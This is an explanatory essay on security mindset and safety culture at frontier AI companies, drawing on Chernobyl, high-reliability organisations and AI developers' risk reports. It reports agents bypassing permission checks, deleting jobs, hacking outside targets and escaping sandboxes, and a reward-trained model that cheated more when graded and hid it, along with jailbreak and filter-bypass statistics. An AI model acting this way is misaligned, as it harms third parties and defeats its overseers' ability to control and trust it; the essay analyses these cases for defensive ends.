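# Security mindset and safety culture in AI companies: how to build them, and how to change them after a public failure

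## What a security mindset and a safety culture are

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, must protect against three main dangers. The first is theft. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the limits the company places on its own service. The second is misuse by customers, a few of whom will want help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. The third is that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a command line, may take steps nobody authorised. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) covered all three in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, though they wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to pose every risk they listed. They classed theft and accidental leaks as "organizational risks", alongside the Chernobyl and Challenger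 disasters, because they thought a company without a strong safety culture was especially prone to both.

Much of the advice on guarding against such things rests on having a security mindset and a safety culture. A security mindset is a person's habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, and of distrusting any assumption the system's safety depends on until somebody has checked it. The idea comes from computer security. A safety culture is an organisation's shared assumptions and norms that determine how much weight it gives to safety when safety conflicts with other goals. The term comes from the nuclear industry, which started using it after Chernobyl, its worst accident.

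### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) illustrated the idea with a children's ant farm. He and a friend opened the box and found no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the manufacturer could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants came by mail. Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. The manufacturer assumes that whoever fills in the card lives at the address on it, and doesn't check.

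Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach the security mindset to undergraduates at the University of Washington, and a student there told a similar story about a car dealership. She had collected her car after a service by giving only her last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but she worked out how a thief could use it and considered whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax.

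Schneier contrasted this habit of thinking about how to make things fail with ordinary engineering, which he said is about making things work. Readers of the essay rightly objected that good engineers also study failure. One described a designer who avoids the strongest bolt available so that, under stress, the bolt breaks before the expensive castings it holds together. Another, Pat Cahalan, drew a better distinction. Cahalan said engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan added that natural failures are often far more likely, so in practice it can be worth listening to the engineer.

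Schneier thought a security mindset, a way of looking at the world, was far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. He had hopes for Kohno's course, but the only evidence he offered was the students' blog. Emmett Shear, a programmer and company founder, commented that he could not build things and break them on the same day. If he is typical, a company should have different people build a system and try to break it, or at least set aside separate time for each. Neither man was writing about AI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky later applied a stricter form of the idea to it.

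### Safety culture after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 explosions destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl during an electrical test. The staff were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam could supply power as it slowed down, until the standby diesel generators took over. That August more than 500 experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna to hear the Soviet account, and the agency's nuclear safety advisory group, INSAG, wrote its report over the following week. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, attributed the disaster to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. Electrical specialists had planned the test. People presumed it would not affect reactor safety, so they gave its safety little attention, and the station's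 staff ran it without formal approval from their own safety group.

INSAG concluded that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as properly reviewed procedures. It barely explained the term, calling it a reinforcement process to use together with "the necessary disciplinary measures".

The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. Five years later, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, acknowledged this and offered a definition. Safety culture is the assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establishes that "as an overriding priority" nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". One half is what management provides, which includes a policy, enough money and staff, clear responsibilities, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior managers. The other half is how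 staff respond. "Overriding" has a concrete meaning here, because INSAG wanted every plant operator to declare that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict.

INSAG also warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It wanted a questioning attitude, similar to what Schneier later described. It expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it wrote the appendix as questions for self-examination rather than a yes/no checklist.

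This definition is incomplete, however, because attention in proportion to significance helps only if people can tell what is significant. The Chernobyl staff thought an electrical test had no significance for the reactor, and they gave it about as much attention as they believed it deserved.

Nobody has settled the wording since. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, guidance from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several definitions, including "The way we do things around here", which the Confederation of British Industry proposed in 1990. The IAEA has broadened its definition, and the 2016 text, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), refers to "protection and safety" rather than to nuclear plants. For a company, the useful sense is the narrow one, how much weight safety gets when it requires giving something up, because everyone supports safety when it requires no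 sacrifice.

The group's first account of Chernobyl did not last. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, it took back a good part of the case against the operators:

- INSAG-1 had reported a rule against continuous operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power. No such rule existed at the time.
- The operators had switched off the emergency core cooling system, but the test schedule required it and the chief engineer had approved it. INSAG still thought this a sign of poor safety culture.
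- The Soviet experts had not mentioned a serious fault in the design of the control rods.

INSAG still called the operators' conduct unsatisfactory in many respects, but it shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and now found deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. This history matters when people use the term "safety culture" after an accident, because the term was introduced with an account of rule-breaking operators, much of which was wrong.

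### Culture, climate and written policy

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (2010) distinguished three levels of culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*. Artifacts are on the surface and include everything a visitor can see or hear, such as offices, meetings, routines and organisation charts. Espoused values are below them and are the things members say they believe in. Basic assumptions are at the bottom, and people take them so much for granted that they no longer discuss them.

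Suppose an AI company holds a safety review before every launch. The review is an artifact, and the company's statement that "We do not release a model we cannot secure" is an espoused value. If everyone in the review takes for granted that the launch will be approved, that belief is the basic assumption, and it is the best predictor of what will happen at the next launch.

A group's assumptions grow out of its successes. In Schein's example, a manager responds to falling sales by proposing more advertising. At first this is only her opinion. If sales recover, and do so again the next time, the group comes to treat her opinion as fact and forgets that it was ever a proposal. His earlier article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* defines culture as the pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed in coping with its problems and teaches to newcomers because they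 have "worked well enough to be considered valid".

People who work with rare dangers can stop checking a safeguard because it has always worked. After a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment in which a company tests its models, has held a hundred times, people may no longer think to check that it holds. Resisting this tendency is much of what high-reliability organisations do. These organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than their conditions would lead one to expect.

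The levels also distinguish safety climate from safety culture, which people often confuse. Safety climate is what employees say in a survey about the priority safety gets at work. Schein counts climate as an artifact, a product of underlying assumptions, so a survey can miss an assumption that nobody is aware of holding. He describes a subordinate who knows that the boss's plan will fail but keeps quiet, because in his culture one does not embarrass a superior. It does not occur to the subordinate that he could do otherwise, so he seems unlikely to report the problem on a questionnaire.

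Written policy is even further from culture. Charters and published lists of values are artifacts too, and the values in them may be only aspirations or rationalisations. Hewlett-Packard advertised consensus and teamwork as "The HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. A safety policy on an AI company's website is likewise weak evidence of what happens when a launch date is at stake.

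Schein advises looking for places where practice and stated values disagree, then asking what drives the practice. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, applies this advice to reactors. Insiders can follow it more easily than outsiders. Schein warns that people who infer assumptions from artifacts alone mostly project their own, as when a visitor from a formal company concludes that an informal one is inefficient. Outsiders who judge AI companies have little evidence except artifacts.

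### Safety and security

Safety is about accidents and security is about adversaries, and the nuclear industry defines safety culture and security culture separately. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* defines security culture as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviours that "support, enhance and sustain nuclear security". The definition of safety culture has similar wording but also describes safety as an overriding priority.

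The difference matters most when someone estimates a risk. An engineer can find out how often a valve and its backup each stick, and multiply the two probabilities if the failures are independent. This makes no sense against a burglar, who will look for one fault that disables both. The multiplication can mislead even for accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters, that organisations multiply small probabilities for single components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk, although many accidents happen while every component works as designed.

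Safety and security sometimes conflict. In a power cut, a door should unlock for safety, so that people can get out, but stay locked for security. For a company, the more important conflict is over information. People can learn from an error only if they hear of it. A reactor of the Chernobyl type had an accident in Leningrad in 1975, which some experts regard as a precursor of Chernobyl. According to the IAEA, the Chernobyl staff did not know the nature or causes of that accident, because the plants did not exchange such information. But a frank description of a weakness that nobody has fixed yet also shows attackers how to exploit it. A company can compromise by telling the people who can fix the problem first and everyone else later. Somebody then has to decide how long to wait, and security is an easy excuse for burying an embarrassing report.

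AI agents don't fit well on either side of this division. An agent that gets around a restriction may have no hostile purpose and may simply have found a gap while looking for a way to complete its task. This looks like an accident, because nobody attacked the company. But it is also the kind of failure Cahalan assigned to security, because something capable of planning looked for the weak point, and failure rates from past use won't predict where it looks next. Ordinary security doesn't quite cover the case either, since the company gave the agent its credentials and its work. Publishing what happened is also awkward, because the next model may be trained on the account.

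Researchers disagree about how much new thinking this requires. Hendrycks and colleagues treat "rogue AIs" as a separate category from organisational accidents. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that risk arises from the way components interact inside real organisations, and that safety science already has the tools to deal with it. They object mainly to talk of hypothetical future inventions. An agent with a password and a network connection is a component of a real system, so their method should cover it, as long as the people applying it assume the agent will search for gaps.

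### Finding a flaw and acting on it

Safety researchers have several terms for how organisations treat warnings. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Normalisation of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named in her study of the Challenger launch, happens when people come to accept a departure from the rules because it has not yet caused harm. In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still punished for recklessness.

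Someone with a security mindset finds the flaw, and the safety culture around that person determines whether anyone acts on it. Either can be missing. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that picked out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but they used past healthcare costs to measure how ill a patient was, and nobody asked how that measure could go wrong. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

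The opposite failure may be more common. An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay once worked for a firm that controlled the heating of public buildings. The reader noticed that anyone who phoned the firm's modem could get into the mainframe without a password. A caller could have switched off the alarms on a school boiler, shut its pressure valves and lit it. The reader nagged the boss for a long time, but the boss had the modem turned off only after the release of *WarGames*, a film in which teenagers dial into a military computer by accident.

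Kroll and colleagues hold that in great disasters, people usually knew the hazard beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept them from acting. This generalization is a little too easy, since investigators can find a warning after almost any accident, and nobody counts the warnings that were not followed by an accident. But hindsight does not explain away the case of the Chernobyl control rods. The rods absorb neutrons, and operators lower them to slow the chain reaction. In this design, each rod had a length of graphite attached below it, with water underneath. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel and the reaction there briefly sped up, so an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power.

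Engineers discovered this at the Ignalina plant in 1983. The chief engineering organisation for the reactors told every such plant that it would restrict the full withdrawal of rods. According to the IAEA's 1992 report, it never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Three years after the discovery, the operators at Chernobyl had withdrawn nearly all the rods when they tried to shut the reactor down. INSAG could not be certain what started the power surge, but judged that the descending rods were probably a decisive factor.

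## Applying a security mindset to an AI project

A project team can turn the habit of asking how things fail into a routine with five steps:

1. Name what must not happen.
2. List the assumptions that prevent it.
3. Ask who or what could break each assumption.
4. Redesign the system so that it depends on fewer assumptions.
5. Test the assumptions that remain.

Steps 1 to 3 produce a threat model, which is a written account of what the company must protect, from whom or what, and which assumptions the protection depends on. Step 4 mostly produces limits on access. Step 5 produces red-team findings, which are what testers learn by attacking the system as an enemy would, at the company's request. The company then uses all of this to write a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

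Teams often start with testing because it is the most concrete step, but they then test only the safeguards they have already thought of.

### Writing the threat model

The first step is to define a specific threat, because "misuse" is too broad to design a defence against. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, describes safeguards meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so tricking the model once would not be enough. The attacker would need a "highly effective universal jailbreak", a method that bypasses the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field and still gets detailed, accurate answers.

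Anthropic wrote down several of the assumptions behind this. It conceded that a non-expert might get a workable plan in one short session and carry it out without further help, and it "provisionally" left that case out of its main analysis. It also listed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help, including finding a jailbreak online, buying one, stealing the model, and misusing the account of a customer Anthropic had exempted from the filters.

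Writing an assumption down helps only if somebody can tell when it stops being true. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic paired assumptions with the evidence that would count against them. The danger there was sabotage by its own models, and the pairs included these:

| Assumption | Evidence that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary security makes it hard to smuggle out model weights | A model of similar ability manages to take the weights, or data of similar size and protection |
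| Humans take part in all critical safety and security research | In some critical function, no expert routinely reviews the model's work in enough depth to spot serious problems |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that one relies on any language model in this way |
| Progress is gradual | A new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one |

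The last pair is the easiest to use because it contains a number that the company already records. The first is harder because, if nobody has a model try to take the weights, evidence against the assumption will never appear and the assumption will look sound.

### Who could break the assumptions

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, examined this question for the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are attractive to thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

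RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. They counted a route of attack if they found that someone had used it in the real world, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, gives the total as 38 routes. The researchers then estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each route, and defined a security level to match each class:

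- Level 1 should withstand amateurs.
- Level 2 should withstand professionals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.
- Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies.
- Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Two years later, Anthropic seems to be around level 3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's second such report, Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers, though the claim about its rivals is its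 own assessment.

Evidence on the other companies is thin. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the five levels to research secrets, which are harder to protect because someone can pass them on in a short conversation. In it, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

The attackers have also changed since 2024. RAND sorted them by resources and skill, and AI now supplies some of both. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who attack more targets faster and with fewer resources. A company still using a 2024 threat model therefore probably underestimates small groups.

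AI agents belong on the list of attackers too, even when nobody has told them to attack anything outside a test. In August 2026, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

### Removing assumptions

The usual way to remove an assumption is least-privilege access, which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. Researchers use model weights all the time, but RAND noted that most of this work does not require reading the whole file. A company can let staff run the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. The company then no longer has to assume that every researcher is honest or that no thief will ever control a researcher's laptop. This doesn't work for the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together,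 because an engineer can memorize it.

Ai.rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its weights. One requires two people to approve access, so security doesn't depend on trusting any single person. Another limits how fast data can leave the network. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so the limit makes stealing them slow enough for somebody to notice. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

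Companies need to apply the same discipline to agents. One Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover any of them. People discovered the problem when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent's credentials had covered only its own jobs, its intentions would have mattered much less. Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the permission bypass.

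Removing assumptions takes money and slows work, so a security mindset conflicts with the company's other goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that it could move its work to isolated networks within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort had gone into finding out how much the isolation would reduce productivity.

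### Why average performance misleads

A company can't remove every assumption, and it usually keeps the assumption that a filter will stop dangerous requests. The percentage a filter blocks, which companies like to report, is much less reassuring than it looks.

Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that it blocks all of *n* attempts is 0.999^*n*, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That chance passes 50% at 693 attempts and is about 99.3% at 5,000.

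In 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters blocked 99.7% of a test set made by disguising 25 harmful biology questions in known ways, and 98.3% of a harder set of successful jailbreaks from outside testers. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past the filters at least once after 231 attempts at the first rate and 41 at the second.

Those are not forecasts, because real attempts are not independent. Many are variations on one idea, and a filter that detects the idea will block them all, so a thousand attempts may be no more likely to succeed than a few independent ones. But attackers also learn from refusals, and a method that works once will often work again. Suppose a filter always blocks 999 methods out of a thousand and never blocks the last one. On a test that tries every method equally often, it scores 99.9%, the same as a filter that fails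 at random on one attempt in a thousand. But an attacker who finds the unblocked method can get through every time.

One remedy is to limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a 1% chance that someone notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker then succeeds only about 9% of the time, even though the filter is no better. This assumes the attacker can't come back under another name, which is one reason to verify customers' identities.

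Repetition can help defenders too, if they look often enough. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic that it monitored at a rate of 0.2%. If an agent makes 100 requests and a monitor samples each at that rate, the chance of sampling at least one is 18%.

Averages over attackers are misleading in the same way. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its filters, 339 people got past them on the first of eight chemical weapons questions. Only four got past them on all eight, taking at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. The filters worked well against the typical participant, but if one of the four had published the method, everyone else could have used it.

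The 50 hours were also hours of human work. By October 2026 Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the people who had competed for Anthropic's bounties, using the same eight questions on three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the details, but if the result is even roughly right, the time a skilled person needs to break a filter is a poor measure of the filter's strength, because an attacker could build such a system too.

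### From red-team findings to a safety case

In its system card for the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that breaking their cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". People who have to fix a system or decide whether to release it need more than this verdict. They need to know which assumption the testers broke, how long it took them, what they knew beforehand, and whether anyone at the company noticed the attack while it was happening. A finding should go to someone with the authority to change the system, and the testers should try again after the change.

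The safety case then connects the findings to a decision. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice safety case for Anthropic on whether its models might take unauthorised actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, and published the safety case with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

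Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a more elaborate argument, with eight main claims about misalignment. The blogger Zvi (2026) went through them one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claim 1 is that the models probably cannot do much covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. The main benefit of setting out an argument in full is that readers can see which claim to attack.

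Zvi's best objection is to Claim 7, that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic listed eight routes to disaster and explained why each was unlikely. Zvi replied that handling those eight is little evidence that the defences would handle an unexpected danger, unless the people who built the defences had not thought about the eight in advance. He is right, and the problem applies to any safety case, because the people who write it choose which questions it answers. An outside reviewer can help by adding questions, but not by only checking the company's answers. The events on Anthropic's contractor platforms show how much a list can leave out.

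### The gap in Anthropic's biological filters

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk with its models and rate the answers. Its bioweapon filters did not run on these conversations from May 2025, when it first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest press account. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Ai.rud.is and Zvi, both drawing on the report, give the same figures.

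The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have caught. This was a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. Anthropic had presented monitoring as a complement to blocking in its 2025 report, but on these platforms the monitors received none of those logs.

Testing one assumption in the 2025 report would have exposed the gap. Anthropic wrote that it let some users reach models without the filters and vetted them manually, checking their organisation's legitimacy and information security. Somebody could have tested this by listing every account whose traffic skipped the filters and comparing the list with the users Anthropic had vetted. The comparison would have revealed tens of thousands of contractors whom Anthropic had not vetted. Their vendors had vetted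 them, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

Other safeguards in the 2025 report come close to covering this gap, but might well have missed it. Anthropic planned to list every place where its models were available, to check that the protections worked in each. It later admitted that its February 2026 Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". People with the same blind spot would probably have left those platforms off the list.

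Anthropic also expected periods with the filters down to be rare, and considered them worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was publicly available. It expected such jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five. On the contractor platforms, the filters were down every day for eleven months. An outage alarm would probably not have gone off, because nothing had crashed and the flag was working as intended.

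It is better to start from all the routes by which anyone reaches a model than from a list of safeguards. A company can test each route by sending a harmless message that the filter should block, then checking that it was blocked and logged. It should repeat the test whenever somebody adds a route or changes a setting.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the human users had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

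This is partly reassuring. People read 92 of the transcripts, and the conclusion about the rest depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were short, but that is reassuring only if an attacker needs long guidance, an assumption Anthropic had called uncertain in 2025.

Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, and it changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Zvi said that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running and hadn't needed a jailbreak.

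### Yudkowsky, Pope and the missing adversary

Some people think this method isn't demanding enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished ordinary paranoia from deep security in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and adds a defence against each. Someone who practises deep security looks for a design whose safety they can explain briefly, with as few assumptions as possible.

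His example is a website's file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and guards the key. The deeper solution is to store only a scrambled version of each password that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. The site can still check a login by scrambling what the user types, and a thief who gets the file finds no passwords in it.

Deep security is step 4 of the five steps, carried out as fully as possible. By this standard, chatbot filters are ordinary paranoia. Anthropic's case for them depends on finding new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, and the company said in 2025 that it expected more to appear.

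Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, thought Yudkowsky was wrong to use computer security as a model for AI. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argued that computer security is so unforgiving because intelligent opponents look for flaws, and that machine learning usually has no such opponent. A network in training does not look for weaknesses in its developers' methods, so in his view the security expert's expectation that every clever idea will fail does not carry over. If a developer does end up with an AI that works against its safeguards, he thought the mistake was creating that AI in the first place.

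One reply is that Pope's point applies only to the model. Some people will try to steal the model or poison its training data whatever the model is like, and ordinary security applies to them. Another reply is that a system can find flaws without wanting to defeat anyone. A strong search for a high score will find whatever produces one, including solutions the designers would have ruled out had they thought of them.

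Yudkowsky is also closer to Pope on this point than their dispute might make him seem. On Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, he had set out a "non-adversarial principle" that developers should never build something that tries to harm them and then try to stop it. Both men want developers to build an AI that isn't trying to escape their control. They disagree about how hard that is and how much developers should rely on having done it.

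The evidence from 2026 counts against relying on it. Ai.rud.is describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet, and in one of those an agent tried to slip malicious code into someone else's software project. The testers had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access, so the rate is weak evidence about normal use. But the models did this without anyone training them to be hostile. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were also working on an evaluation.

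A different experiment in the August report supports Pope's view that the place to intervene is training. Anthropic trained an early version of its model Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means. According to Zvi's account, the resulting model cheated more often when it could tell that something was grading it, and often tried to hide the cheating if told that someone would check. It still looked fairly well behaved when nothing was grading it. So training made the model an adversary in some situations and left it much as it was in others. Anthropic already does some intervention in training, such as having a model check its training tasks for any that reward power-seeking.

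Yudkowsky's argument holds up best for the systems around the model. Zvi wants companies to assume that an AI can escape its sandbox, as he notes Anthropic mostly does, instead of treating each escape as the result of a particular mistake. A neural network has no short argument for its safety, because nobody designed or fully understands its parts. People do design the model's credentials and network connections, so those can have one. For example, an agent with no path to the internet cannot attack a stranger's server, whatever it learned in training.

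## Borrowing the practices of nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson explained why he left OpenAI in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In passages that Zvi reprinted, Robinson wrote that AI companies "need to run like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, keeping reactors from melting down or helping the financial system grow without collapsing.

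In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who might tick the wrong box after sleeping badly. The airline has enough fail-safes that this mistake alone won't bring down the plane. Robinson said AI companies don't have that kind of infrastructure yet.

Whether he is right about the hiring doesn't depend on his motives, though some readers dismissed him as one more employee who discovered his conscience after making his money. OpenAI could rebut his claim by pointing to a few former reactor operators or crash investigators on its staff. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company instead talked about working with more outside evaluators, monitoring models in real time and pausing training when necessary.

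### Five traits of high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company as high-reliability organisations. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) drew on that work and described five traits that such organisations share. An AI company can turn each trait into a practice.

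Weick and his colleagues called one trait preoccupation with failure, meaning that people treat a small surprise as a possible sign of something worse. Aircraft carrier crews walk the flight deck in a line looking for loose bolts, because a jet engine can suck one in. The equivalent in a training run is an alert that nobody can explain and that seems to have done no harm. The team can log each alert, assign it to a named person, and refuse to begin the next stage of the run while a serious one remains unexplained. Most will turn out to be trivial, so managers have to accept some wasted days.

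Another trait is reluctance to simplify. When an agent gets out of its sandbox, reviewers should have to write down at least one alternative to "somebody misconfigured it" and the evidence that would distinguish the two. Misconfiguration is an attractive explanation because it is quick to repair. If it were the whole explanation, agents in properly configured sandboxes would not try to get out. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs.

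Sensitivity to operations means knowing what state the system is in now, which may differ from the state its designers intended. Nuclear plants maintain this knowledge through change control. An American plant operator may alter a reactor without asking the regulator only if the change passes eight tests. For example, the change must not make an accident more than minimally more frequent, or make possible a type of accident that nobody has analysed. An AI company could similarly require a record of every change to a network rule, a filter setting or an agent's permissions, naming the person who made the change, a second person who checked which safeguards depend on it, and the date it expires. The flag that disabled Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms lasted eleven months. If it had expired every 30 days, somebody would have had to decide about ten times whether to renew it.

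Commitment to resilience means expecting some failures to get past every precaution and practising the response. In a drill for a training run, someone announces without warning that an agent has reached the open internet, then times the staff as they revoke its credentials, disconnect the cluster and restore an earlier copy of the model. A drill should also set off the automatic controls. Robinson cited a recent failure at OpenAI in which a model in training got around its internet restrictions. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, the monitoring system alerted the staff but failed to shut the model down as its designers had intended. A realistic drill could have exposed this fault.

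The 1999 article called the last trait "underspecification of structures", which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed deference to expertise. An aircraft carrier's crew follows rank in routine work, but when flight operations get busy or dangerous, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Before a launch, an AI company can name the person who understands each safeguard best and agree that this person will decide what to do with it in an emergency, even if a vice-president is present. For a network fault, that person is probably an infrastructure engineer rather than the researcher who trained the model. Robinson's complaint about hiring also applies here, because a company has to employ these experts before it can defer to them.

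Checklists help with all five. The US Army Air Corps adopted them for pilots after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its experienced crew had forgotten to release a lock on the control surfaces. A launch checklist could include sending a test message through every route to the model and reviewing the accounts exempt from the filters. Checklists help people remember known steps but do little to protect against dangers nobody has thought of.

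The evidence for the five traits is weaker than their popularity suggests. The researchers mostly studied organisations that were already doing well, and they did not check whether similar organisations with bad records lacked the traits. The practices require few resources, so a company can reasonably adopt them anyway, but it shouldn't treat them as proof that it is safe.

### How much redundancy helps

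Robinson asks above all for redundancy, meaning several safeguards against the same danger. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. Engineers call this share beta. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. The chance that all three fail separately is 0.0095³, less than one in a million, so the joint failure rate is about one in 2,000. That is some 500 times the rate the company would have calculated by assuming independence.

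The same formula shows what happens as the company adds safeguards:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

A second safeguard is well worth adding, but a third adds little and a fourth almost nothing. Reducing shared failures from 5% to 1% would help much more, bringing the failure rate for three safeguards down to about one in 10,000. The shared percentage would have to fall to 0.01% before independent failures mattered as much as shared ones.

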